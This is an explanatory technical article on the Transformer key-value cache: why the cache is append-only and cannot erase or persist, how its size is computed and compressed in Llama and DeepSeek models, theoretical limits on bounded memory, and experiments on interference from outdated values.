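# Working with a Transformer's write-once key-value memory: what it cannot erase or carry over, and what is used instead

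## What a Transformer stores for each token, and what it cannot do with it

A Transformer is a neural network that handles a sequence, such as text, by letting each position draw information directly from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some form of it. As the model processes text, it computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, or piece of text, and stores them for use at every later step. These stored pairs are its working memory for that text.

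A Transformer only adds key-value pairs to its memory. It cannot change a pair when later text makes it wrong, and the whole store normally disappears when the call to the model ends. Someone who asks a single question will rarely notice these limits, but they cause problems when facts change within the context, as in a log of a patient's readings, or when a job runs longer than one call.

### From tokens to attention

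A Transformer processes text in units called tokens. In *What are KV caches really?*, Lockwood (2026) roughly equates a token with an English word, though many tokens are only fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In the original Transformer, the stack that produces the output had six layers and used vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately.

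Inside the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value flows into the result. For all tokens at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

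where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. In a language model, the output for the token at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad w_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the stored values. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ first keeps them from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large scores would leave almost no gradient through the softmax for training.

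An outdated value still contributes to the average that attention computes. Suppose a log gives a blood pressure of 120 and later one of 125, and the query for "current blood pressure" scores 2 against the older key and 3 against the newer one. The weights are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the old value supplies more than a quarter of the average. If the model has learned to separate the two scores by 10 points instead of 1, the old value's weight drops below 0.005 percent, but it never reaches zero because an exponential is always positive. The formula also doesn't mark entries as current or obsolete. Vaswani and colleagues supply word order by adding position signals to the input vectors, and a model has to learn in training to prefer the later of two matching entries.

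Each layer runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices. The original design used eight heads in each of six layers, so each token had 48 key–value pairs. "The key" of a token is shorthand for all of its keys.

The sums above stop at $t$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) describes this as letting position $j$ influence position $i$ only if $j \leq i$. A model that learns by predicting the next token needs the mask because it could otherwise read that token from its input.

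### Why a cached pair never changes

Work on a request has two stages. In prefill, the model runs all the input tokens through its layers and stores their keys and values in the KV cache. Generation then proceeds as a loop. The model uses the cached keys and values to predict a next token, appends that token to the text, computes the new token's own key and value, adds them to the cache and starts again. Leaving out the mask, which has nothing to hide from the newest token, *BeaconKV* (2026) writes one step as

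$$o_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{t+1}\,[K\,\|\,k_{t+1}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V\,\|\,v_{t+1}]$$

where the double bar means "attach at the end". The old $K$ and $V$ go through untouched. Without a cache, as Lockwood notes, the user would sit through the prefill delay again for every single token.

The model doesn't need to recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens because they would be the same. In the bottom layer, the key and value at position $i$ depend only on the token and its position. Because of the causal mask, that layer's output at position $i$ mixes in values only from positions 1 to $i$. The next layer computes its key and value for position $i$ from that output, so they also depend only on positions 1 to $i$, and the same is true of every higher layer. Appending token $i+1$ therefore doesn't change any of them.

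The causal mask keeps a token's stored keys and values from changing when later tokens arrive. Attention alone doesn't guarantee this. The original Transformer also had an encoder, a separate stack for reading the source sentence, in which every position attends to every other, including later ones. Appending a word to the source sentence changes the keys and values of all the earlier words from the second layer up, so the encoder can revise how it represents the start of the sentence based on the end. A language model with a causal mask cannot do this, so its cache is write-once, meaning that later input adds entries but doesn't change existing ones.

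When the log reaches the reading of 125, the model adds pairs for the new tokens and leaves the pairs for 120 unchanged. The model can still use the old pairs, since a stored pair "may contribute to the attention outputs of all future decoding steps" (*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, 2026). Engineers value this permanence because it saves computation. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) relies on it to reuse old pairs without recomputing them, which is safe as long as the model and the token history have not changed.

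### Weights, cache and text outside the model

People speak of a language model's "memory" when they mean any of three different stores.

| Store | What it holds | How long it lasts | How one fact in it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge from training | Across all calls | Further training, or a direct edit to the weights |
| KV cache | Keys and values for the current context | Normally until the call ends | The model can only append |
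| Text outside the model | Notes, files, databases, logs of conversations | Until someone deletes it | Ordinary editing |

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weights from cache by how long each keeps information. The feed-forward layers hold long-term associations compressed into them during training, such as the name of a celebrity, and these typically stay fixed afterwards. Attention holds short-term associations, such as the surname of a person just introduced in the context, and the system discards them when inference ends.

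The cache stores a row for each token, like a database table, but without a database's usual controls. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as implicit memory, a by-product of the model's computation. The architecture fixes how the model reads it, and it lacks "independent addressing or update control". Text stored outside the model does have those controls. In the comparison in *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), external stores allow explicit adding, revising, merging and deleting, and they give the strongest support for recording where an item came from and proving that it has been deleted. The paper groups caches with weights in a family where updates are harder to localize and auditing is weakest.

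Outside text reaches the model only when some system places it in the context, and the model then caches it as keys and values like everything else there. Correcting a file does not change a cache that the model built from the old version.

### A memory that can erase

Neural networks with a rewritable memory are older than the Transformer. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attached a memory matrix with a fixed number of rows to a network called the controller, which learns what to read and write. Reading works much as in attention: the result is a weighted average of the rows, with weights that add up to 1. Writing takes two steps. The controller produces a weight $w_t(i)$ for each row $i$, an erase vector $e_t$ with components between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. The machine first reduces each row $M(i)$, component by component, and then adds to it:

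$$\tilde M_t(i)=M_{t-1}(i)\,[\,1-w_t(i)\,e_t\,]$$

$$M_t(i)=\tilde M_t(i)+w_t(i)\,a_t$$

Suppose a row's single component holds 120. With a weight and an erase value of 1, the erase step brings it to 0, and adding 125 leaves 125. Without the erase step, the row would hold 245. With a weight of 0.5, the row ends at 60 plus 62.5, or 122.5, which matches neither reading. If the weight or the erase value is 0, the erase step leaves the row unchanged. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes the erase term as indicating "obsolete or inaccurate content", which has to be identified when the readings in a log change.

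Attention keeps the add and has no erase. Zhong and colleagues make the comparison exact by writing different architectures as updates to one memory matrix $S$. For softmax attention without its normalizing denominator, the update is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

where $\phi$ is a mapping of the key that reproduces the exponential match score. Everything in $S_{t-1}$ carries over in full. Once they put the denominator back, old content shrinks at each step by a factor of about $(t-1)/t$ in a long context. That is dilution, and it falls on every old entry alike, whether later text has contradicted it or not. (They also describe a selective alternative, the delta rule, which a later section on trained layers takes up.)

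When a Neural Turing Machine overwrites something in memory, the old content is lost, and because its write weights can spread over several rows, an update meant for one row can damage its neighbours. A Transformer never loses details this way because it writes each cache entry once and doesn't change it, which is also why it cannot erase. Zhoubian and colleagues describe the cache as having high fidelity and low compression, so the model can quote a phone number from thousands of tokens back.

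### The two limits

The *erasure limit* is that a standard Transformer has no operation for removing or replacing a stored fact. When it processes new tokens, it only appends their keys and values to the cache.

The *carry-over limit* is that nothing the model reads or works out in one call reaches a later call unless some system saves it and supplies it again. This is because a call doesn't change the weights, and its cache is discarded when the call ends.

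Both limits apply to what the model itself can do. An engineer can delete entries from the cache, but *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entries after the deleted span still carry its influence.

A Transformer cannot erase an old entry, but it can learn to give it almost no weight, as in the case of the 10-point gap. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave language models streams in which the same labels repeatedly received new values, then asked for the latest value of each. With only three values per label, the lightest load tested, their medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. Some Transformers have a dedicated mechanism for reducing the weight of old entries. *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) describes an existing design with forget gates, learned factors that lower the attention scores of older entries until the system can safely delete the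 lowest-scoring ones. In that design, scores fall steadily with an entry's age, much as if the model could see only a window of recent text. The gate therefore cannot suppress one obsolete reading without also suppressing the instruction just before it. Any entry that the model ignores but does not delete can still match a later query.

Despite the carry-over limit, a server can save a cache to disk, since it is an array of numbers. OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours for saved caches on its recent models, and Microsoft's *prompt caching* page describes moving keys and values to storage attached to the GPU for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's service reuses a saved cache only when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens, so the cache gives the model no information that the request doesn't already contain. Reusing it makes the request faster and cheaper because the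 model doesn't have to process those tokens again.

### How the limits show in use

The erasure limit is most visible when a model answers with an old value. Wang and Sun illustrate this with three blood-pressure readings, 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, where the only right answer for the latest reading is 125. As they raised the number of values per label from 3 to 400, accuracy fell, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same label. Telling the models to forget the earlier values barely helped. Li and colleagues offer a reason that follows from the write-once cache. An instruction that arrives after prefill can compete with the stored evidence but cannot rewrite it.

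Memory can also run out, because the cache grows with every token and the model cannot delete outdated entries to free space. A reading that has changed 400 times takes up 400 sets of entries, although only the latest is current. *BeaconKV* calls the cache's growth a major bottleneck for long contexts and long reasoning.

A Transformer's key-value memory does not carry over between sessions, so the model has no record of earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so a developer has to send the full conversation with each request. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers, but only until five minutes after the last request. When an assistant recalls something from last week, some system has stored it and put it back into the context.

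The quickest check on a wrong answer is to read the exact text the model received. If the right fact is missing, the fault lies in what the system saved or supplied, and better attention would not have helped. If the right fact appears alongside older versions of itself, the first cause to suspect is the model's inability to erase those versions, though it may also have failed to find the fact or reasoned badly from it. A controlled test is needed to tell these causes apart.

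## Working out what the cache costs and what a smaller memory must lose

Because the cache grows by the same amount with every token, its size is easy to predict. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives it in bytes as

$$M = 2\,L\,H_{kv}\,d_h\,b\,T$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d_h$ the length of a key or value, $b$ the bytes per number and $T$ the number of tokens. The factor of 2 covers the key and the value.

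Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, which makes

$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128\times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 42 GB, and a million tokens take 328 GB, which is more than the combined 320 GB of memory on four Nvidia H100 chips. The model's weights take 140 GB, so beyond about 427,000 tokens the cache for one text is larger than the model.

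### Fewer and smaller numbers per token

Developers have shrunk the cache by reducing each factor in the formula. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) traces the reductions from Meta's first Llama models to those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table gives the main steps in decimal units, excluding the model weights. The models also differ in depth and size, so not all of each drop comes from the method named.

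| Model | Main saving | Bytes per token | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | None: 64 heads per layer, each with its own keys and values | 2,621,440 | 2.6 TB |
| Llama 3 70B | Eight query heads share each key-value head | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One compressed vector per token and layer | About 70,000 | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One entry for several tokens, mostly at 8 bits | About 3,500 | 3.5 GB |
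| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Entries shared between layers, at 4 bits | 890 | 890 MB |

*Grouped-query attention* reduces the number of key-value heads. Llama 3 70B still computes 64 queries per token in each layer, but each group of eight uses the same keys and values, which makes the cache eight times smaller. Cache size can vary widely among models of similar size. LLaMA 7B, which has separate keys and values for each head, needs 512 KiB per token, while Mistral 7B needs 128 KiB and Qwen2.5-7B needs 56 KiB. Every token keeps its own entry in every layer, so the model can still attend to all of them. However, eight heads that could each have stored something different about a token now share one key and one value for it.

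*Latent attention* shrinks the cache further. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that a learned projection compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter vector, and the model caches only that vector. According to Singh, the vector in the earlier DeepSeek-V2 has 576 numbers, 64 of which carry position. Llama 3 70B, by comparison, stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. Each token still has its own entry in DeepSeek-V2, but 576 numbers cannot hold arbitrary keys and values for 128 heads, so the model must learn during training to produce keys and values that fit.

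DeepSeek trains its projection together with the rest of the model, and that training matters. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the key and value projections of two small, already trained models to half their rank, which restricts the vectors to half as many independent directions. The discarded half carried less than 5 percent of the total by a standard measure, yet at most 15 percent of the generated tokens matched the original output. Token matching is a harsh test, because one changed token can change the rest of the text, but the models' predicted probabilities also changed a lot.

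Storing each number in fewer bits works on finished models too. From published results, Singh concludes that 8-bit storage does not reduce quality, and that 4-bit storage reduces it almost imperceptibly if the method handles the keys carefully. Some positions in a key vector regularly hold much larger numbers than others, and a rounding scale wide enough for those would be too coarse for the rest, so good methods give each position its own scale. At 2 bits, which would reduce the 328 GB to about 41 GB, simple rounding fails and only specially designed formats work.

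Rounding keeps every entry but makes each one slightly less precise. This can harm exact recall, because similar keys become harder to tell apart and the model may recall a digit incorrectly. Much of the evidence for low precision uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text on average, so one wrong digit in a phone number barely changes it. Singh therefore advises testing a 2-bit cache on tasks that depend on one particular position in the text before deploying it.

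### Entries that tokens or layers share

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces the number of entries by blending those of neighbouring tokens. In the simpler of its two versions, $m$ entries $c_1,\dots,c_m$ become

$$c=\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\odot c_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies number by number and the weights $s_j$, which the model computes from the tokens, add up to 1 at each position in the vector. The blended entry serves as both key and value. With a million tokens, the cache comes to about 2 percent of a 16-bit grouped-query cache with eight key-value heads.

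Unlike the earlier methods, this one does not keep a separate entry for each token. If two tokens have the values 120 and 125 at some position and are weighted equally, the blended entry has 122.5 there, and the original values can't be recovered from that number. The model can learn weights that favour a digit over the filler next to it, and it keeps the most recent tokens unblended in a sliding window. Further back, how well an exact string is preserved depends on the learned weights. Blending also makes correction harder, because nobody can delete one token's share of a blended entry without changing its neighbour's.

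The layer settings in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) show how its cache gets down to 890 bytes per token. The model has 40 layers:

- The first 2 layers see only the latest 128 tokens, so their cache doesn't grow.
- The next 18 form three groups of six. Each group shares one store, with one entry for every two tokens.
- The last 20 all share a single store, with one entry per token.

Together that makes $3\times\tfrac12+1=2.5$ entries per token, compared with 80 in Llama 3 70B, which has one in each layer. An entry consists of 512 numbers at 4 bits plus a one-byte scale for every 16 of them, or 288 bytes. Each entry also has a search key of 128 numbers at 4 bits, which takes 68 bytes if every 32 numbers share a scale byte. The total is $2.5\times(288+68)=890$ bytes per token, or 890 MB for a million tokens. The model also needs memory that doesn't grow with the text, for its weights (552 billion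 parameters in the main network alone) and for the sliding windows.

The new design is in one respect safer for exact recall than blending everywhere, because the digits of a phone number have separate entries again in the last 20 layers, although those layers can no longer each store their own version. It also adds a different risk. For each query, a layer compares search keys to choose 512 entries from the shared store and reads only those, so it can miss a fact that is still in the cache.

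DeepSeek reports that 4-bit storage lowered performance only marginally and that V4.1-Flash does better overall than V4-Flash. But V4.1-Flash is also nearly twice as large and was trained on more data, so we can't tell from its better scores how much recall the compression alone loses.

### Rebuilding the cache instead of storing it

The tokens and the weights determine every number in the cache, so a system can discard the cache and recompute it. Qasim and colleagues had six models with up to 4 billion parameters generate 30 tokens with a cache, then again without one by reprocessing the whole text for each new token. The outputs were identical, but generating without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

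Rebuilding the cache takes longer for long contexts. Singh calculates that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would need 25 seconds to rebuild the cache of Llama 3 70B for 128,000 tokens, compared with 0.66 seconds to fetch a saved copy over an ordinary link inside the server. These figures come from hardware specifications, not measurements.

A system can also store one part of the cache and recompute another. DeepSeek keeps the shared entries of V4.1-Flash for at least 72 hours but the sliding-window entries for only a few minutes. Rebuilding the sliding-window entries exactly would require reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer involved. DeepSeek instead reprocesses 128 tokens in total and accepts slightly different entries, which hardly affect the answers in its own tests.

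The Llama cache for a text is about 150,000 times larger than the text itself. With a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens, each token can be stored in 17 bits, so a million tokens take about 2 MB.

### Why a bounded memory must lose something

The text grows as a job goes on, so some models give some of their layers a fixed-size state, a memory whose size doesn't depend on the length of the input. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B as using such a state in 48 of its 64 layers. Only the other 16 count in the cache formula, and together they add 65,536 bytes per token.

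Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a limit on such memories. In the task behind the proof, a model reads $n$ pairs of a key and a value, scattered among filler tokens, and then has to give the value for one of the keys. Each value is a random draw from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. According to the theorem, no model can combine these properties:

- **Bounded step cost:** the work per token does not grow with the length of the input.
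- **Bounded state:** the memory never exceeds a fixed number of bits, $q$.
- **Strong recall:** the number of pairs that the model can recall grows in proportion to the length of the input.

The proof counts bits. The model answers from its state alone, so everything it knows about the values has to be in those $q$ bits. Picking out one random value among $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. If the model may be wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a standard result called Fano's inequality puts the requirement at no less than $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1$ bits. Because the values are independent, knowing some of them doesn't help with the others, and the requirements add up:

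$$n\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1\big]\le q \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\le\frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1}$$

The length of the input doesn't appear in the bound, so recall cannot keep pace with it. (Zhou says the denominator is positive whenever the model beats random guessing. With 131,072 tokens it turns negative once about 94 percent of the answers are wrong, but nobody would use such a memory.)

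This proof doesn't depend on the step cost, because a bounded state and ever-growing recall are incompatible however long the model spends on each token. Zhou describes a way to get both by giving up speed and rereading the whole input for every question. That works only if the stored input doesn't count as part of the state, since otherwise the state grows with the text. Extra computation therefore helps only if the text has been kept.

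A memory that is a 128 by 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers has $128\times128\times16=262{,}144$ bits. With a vocabulary of 131,072, each value needs 17 bits, so the memory can store at most $262{,}144/17$, or about 15,400, pairs without errors. Zhou's formula gives a slightly looser limit of 16,384 because it subtracts 1 from the 17 bits to allow for errors, which is unnecessary for a perfect memory. A full model has many such matrices, so its limit is correspondingly higher.

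In practice, models recall far less than their theoretical ceiling. Zhou trained two-layer models on a vocabulary of 32 tokens and counted how many pairs they could recall with at least 90 percent accuracy from sequences of 64 tokens. A Transformer recalled 16. A model with gated linear attention, which can weaken old content, recalled 4, and a plain linear attention model with a state of the same size recalled 1. No model reached even 0.1 percent of its ceiling. Such small models may have trained badly, but the gap between two states of equal size suggests that the way a model writes to its memory matters well before the memory reaches its theoretical capacity.

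The bound also applies only to facts that the memory must hold at the same time. If a log records a patient's blood pressure 400 times and the only question will be about the latest reading, a fixed-size memory could in principle stay correct forever by storing one value and replacing it with each new reading. It could not also answer every possible question about the earlier 399 readings. A bounded memory has to lose something, but a good update rule could make it lose outdated information.

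### Why softmax attention recalls better

The simplest fixed-size memory adds up the products of values and keys in a matrix, $S=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$. Zhong and colleagues work out how well such a memory can return what it stored. Reading with the key $k_i$ gives

$$S k_i = v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i)+\sum_{j\neq i} v_j\,(k_j\cdot k_i)$$

The first term is the value we want, scaled by a number. The rest is noise from the other pairs whose keys overlap with $k_i$.

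Suppose the memory holds a blood pressure of 120 under the key $(1, 0)$ and a pulse of 70 under $(0.6, 0.8)$. The keys have a dot product of 0.6, so a query for the blood pressure returns $120+0.6\times70=162$. Dividing by the total weight of 1.6, as some linear models do, gives about 101, which is still wrong.

Keys that are all at right angles to each other would cause no noise, but in 128 dimensions there is room for only 128 of them. For random keys of length $d_k$ and $N$ stored pairs, Zhong and colleagues find

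$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}}\approx\frac{N}{d_k}$$

where both are squared magnitudes. With $d_k=128$, the noise is as strong as the signal at 128 pairs, less than a hundredth of the 15,400 that the bits would allow. Recall doesn't stop dead at that point, because a model that only has to pick the closest known value can tolerate some noise. Beyond it, though, errors mount quickly. Better update rules can use the same matrix more efficiently.

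Softmax attention takes the exponential of each match score, which widens the gap between a full match and a partial one. If the scores for blood pressure and pulse are 10 and 6, in the same proportion as the overlaps of 1 and 0.6, the weights come to 0.98 and 0.02, and the query returns 119. For random keys, with scores divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ as usual, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}}\approx\frac{N}{\exp\!\big(2(\sqrt{d_k}-1)\big)}$$

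At $d_k=128$ the noise catches up with the signal only at about 900 million pairs.

A fixed-size matrix cannot reproduce the exponential exactly, because it would have to store each key in an expanded form with infinitely many components. Zhong and colleagues found that limited numerical precision cuts the expansion off after seven or eight orders, but the seventh order alone has $128^7$ components, more than 500 trillion. Softmax attention avoids this problem by storing every key and value separately and computing the scores when a query arrives. This gives it sharp recall, but it takes more memory and computation as the store grows.

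Both ratios assume random keys, but the keys in a log of changing readings are not random. Every entry for "blood pressure" has to match the same query, so the keys resemble each other and their scores lie close together. The exponential then has little difference to amplify, which may be why the models in Wang and Sun's test went wrong at a few hundred values per label rather than at hundreds of millions.

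## Testing whether old values crowd out the latest one

When a model reports an outdated blood pressure, the text may have been too long, the question too hard, or the older readings too similar to the latest one. Only competition from similar items counts as interference. Wang and Sun designed their test of repeatedly updated labels to keep the question easy and the competition strong. (They call the labels keys, but these are words in the text, not the key vectors in the cache.)

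### How to run the test

1. Pick 46 categories as labels and collect 400 words for each, of roughly equal length.
2. Begin the prompt by explaining the task and naming the labels to track.
3. Give every label the same number of values from its own category. Shuffle the updates, but never put the same label twice in a row.
4. End by asking for the current value of each label, in a fixed sentence that a program can check.
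5. Repeat with fresh words and more updates, from 3 values per label up to 400, and record the share of labels that the model gets right.

With two labels, the stream might be "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; tools: hammer". The right answers are Pollock and hammer, and the model doesn't have to calculate anything. At 400 values per label, the stream has 18,400 pairs, so it's worth checking first that it fits in the context window.

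*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) uses a shorter version of the test, which updates one attribute of one person, such as their mood or occupation, up to 96 times. The prompts had at most a few hundred tokens, but Mistral 7B still gave the latest value only 44 percent of the time after 16 values.

In either version, the tester should sort the wrong answers as well as count them, because earlier values of the same label are the sign of interference. A model may also return a value of another label, a word that never appeared, or nothing.

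### What happens as updates accumulate

Wang and Sun tested models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, all available by May 2025. With shuffled updates, accuracy fell log-linearly, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubled. Going from 3 to 6 values therefore lowers accuracy about as much as going from 200 to 400. At 400 values per label, the largest models still had fairly high accuracy, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero.

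Without shuffling, accuracy instead stayed almost perfect up to a threshold, then fell to nearly zero. Larger models of the same family had higher thresholds. A system that reads an orderly log could therefore pass every small test and fail at a somewhat larger load. The test should be at least as large as the real job.

At light loads, the wrong answers were mostly the values just before the latest one. As the load grew, they came from further back, and at the heaviest loads the models also produced more and more words that had never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) classified 9,753 wrong answers from a similar test. Of these, 56 percent were earlier values of the same label, 42.5 percent gave no value at all, and only 0.2 percent were words from outside the stream. The two papers disagree about what happens at the heaviest loads, but in both, a model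 that gives a wrong value usually gives an old one.

### Separating interference from length

More updates also make the text longer, so the basic test can't separate the effect of old values from the effect of length. Wang and Sun therefore held the text fixed at 46 labels with 125 or 350 values each and varied only how many labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100 percent right with 2 labels and less than 5 percent with 46. Length can't explain the drop because it stayed the same, but so did the number of old values per label. Only the number of answers the model had to find and write out grew, so this control shows a limit on how many labels a model can track at once and is less informative about the effect of any one label's old values.

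Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested the old values directly. They asked about one variable and made a copy of each prompt in which the earlier assignments went to new names of the same length. The copy kept every value, every line position, the final assignment and the question, but the variable in question now had no old values. The models answered these copies almost perfectly. With the old values restored, Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

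| Length of prompt | 2 old values | 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lines | 91% | 51% |
| 40 lines | 85% | 45% |
| 80 lines | 70% | 38% |

Longer prompts make the problem worse when they contain old values of the variable, but length has very little effect otherwise. Of the 333 wrong answers in runs with two, four or eight old values, 331 were old values of the right variable. It took harder prompts to make larger models fail. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o returned an old value in 7 of 50 prompts, but made no mistakes on copies that used a different variable name in the earlier entries. Anyone who suspects interference in a real log can test for it the same way, by renaming the variable in its earlier entries and checking whether the answer becomes correct.

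### Earlier values against later ones

Psychologists distinguish proactive interference, in which earlier items harm the recall of later ones, from retroactive interference, in which later items harm the recall of earlier ones. Chattaraj and Raj compared the two by giving 39 models the same streams and asking for either each label's latest value or its first.

With three values per label, the models averaged about 94 percent accuracy on both first and latest values. With 300, they averaged 25 percent on first values and 3 percent on latest values. All 39 models did better on first values over the whole range, the reverse of the usual result in people. The gap varied widely between models. On a score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 178 and 170.

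Part of the gap may come from the layout of the stream. It opens with one value for each of the 46 labels, so the answers to the first-value question are all together at the start, whereas the latest values are mixed in with other updates. Some of the figures also look unreliable. The score is supposed to be the area under the accuracy curve, yet GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score even though GPT-5 got 38 percent right at the heaviest load and o1 got 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo has results at every load, although its window of about 16,000 tokens cannot hold a stream of 13,800 pairs. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any single model's score because it appeared in every model.

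### Size, context window and precision

A longer context window lets a model read a longer log, but it doesn't seem to help the model pick the latest entry. Wang and Sun scored 30 open models on their whole accuracy curves. Model size predicted the score (p = 0.005), but window length did not (p = 0.89). Together they explained only 26 percent of the differences in score.

Chattaraj and Raj found that model size explained 49 percent of the differences between models for first values but only 6 percent for latest values, which could be chance. They had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and their sample included many mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Wang and Sun's tests, such models often did no better than much smaller ordinary models, so a high parameter count doesn't guarantee better results.

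Compressing the weights can make interference worse without much effect on overall accuracy. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati stored the weights of three models in 4 bits instead of 16. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on word values after 64 updates dropped from 81 to 68 percent, although its accuracy across all their tests fell only from 97.6 to 96.5 percent. The other two models also lost accuracy on words under heavy interference. They found no such loss when the values were numbers. Anyone planning to run a compressed model should therefore test the compressed version with the kind of values the real log contains.

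### Telling the model to forget

People can often set outdated information aside when someone tells them to. Wang and Sun tried several ways of asking a model to do the same:

- An instruction to forget all previous updates to a label raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. Wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction.
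- Asking the model to concentrate on the updates that followed, or announcing that a new session had begun, helped just as little.
- Asking the model to work out first which part of the text mattered didn't help at all. The models correctly said that the answers were near the end, then still got them wrong.
- A staged exchange did help. The researchers inserted a question about all the labels, an invented reply, and a new message introducing the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

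The staged exchange makes the model discount everything before it, including facts that still hold. Accuracy also kept falling as the number of updates increased.

A note attached to one old value can work better than a general instruction to forget. In 600 of Guo and colleagues' dialogues, an old preference was mentioned again shortly before the question. Qwen2.5-7B answered 12 percent of these correctly, though the repeated mention could sometimes be mistaken for a change of mind. When the mention included a note that the preference was no longer current, accuracy rose to 62.5 percent, about the same as when neutral text replaced the mention.

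Even a clear note can make a model give the old value more often if the note is too close to the question. In a separate comparison, Qwen gave the old value 15 percent of the time when the note was far back in the dialogue and 37 percent when it came just before the question. GPT-4o never gave the old value with the note in either position. For weaker models, it's safer not to repeat the old value near the question.

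Repeating the current value just before the question usually helps more. It raised accuracy from 41 to 98.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and from 42 to 65 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. However, the program that adds the reminder must already have the current value, so it could often answer the question itself.

### How far newer models still show the effect

Guo and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on newer models. Across 36 scenarios, one record in a log of 384 exchanges had 256 old identifiers before its current one.

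| Model | How it answered | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Directly | 0 of 36 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | Directly | 3 of 36 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | After one sentence of reasoning | 4 of 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | After long reasoning | 34 of 36 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | After reasoning | 36 of 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | After reasoning | 36 of 36 | 0 |

For a single value with a few hundred updates, the best reasoning models no longer show the effect. Four of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, also planned venue bookings or session schedules after the requirements had changed several times. They gave the best possible plan in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other replies were unusable or unfinished, and none was a plan based on outdated requirements.

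Earlier results for reasoning models were much worse. Wang and Sun compared four models with their reasoning versions and found that only one reasoning version did better. The reasoning versions also reached their output limit at around 100 updates. In the comparison of 39 models, o1 ranked 35th on latest values. Models in those tests had to give values for 46 labels at once, which probably accounts for much of the difference. GPT-5 made no mistakes with one record but scored only 99 out of about 188 with 46 labels. Asking for one value at a time is therefore a sensible precaution, although nobody has compared the two ways of asking on the same reasoning model with the same settings.

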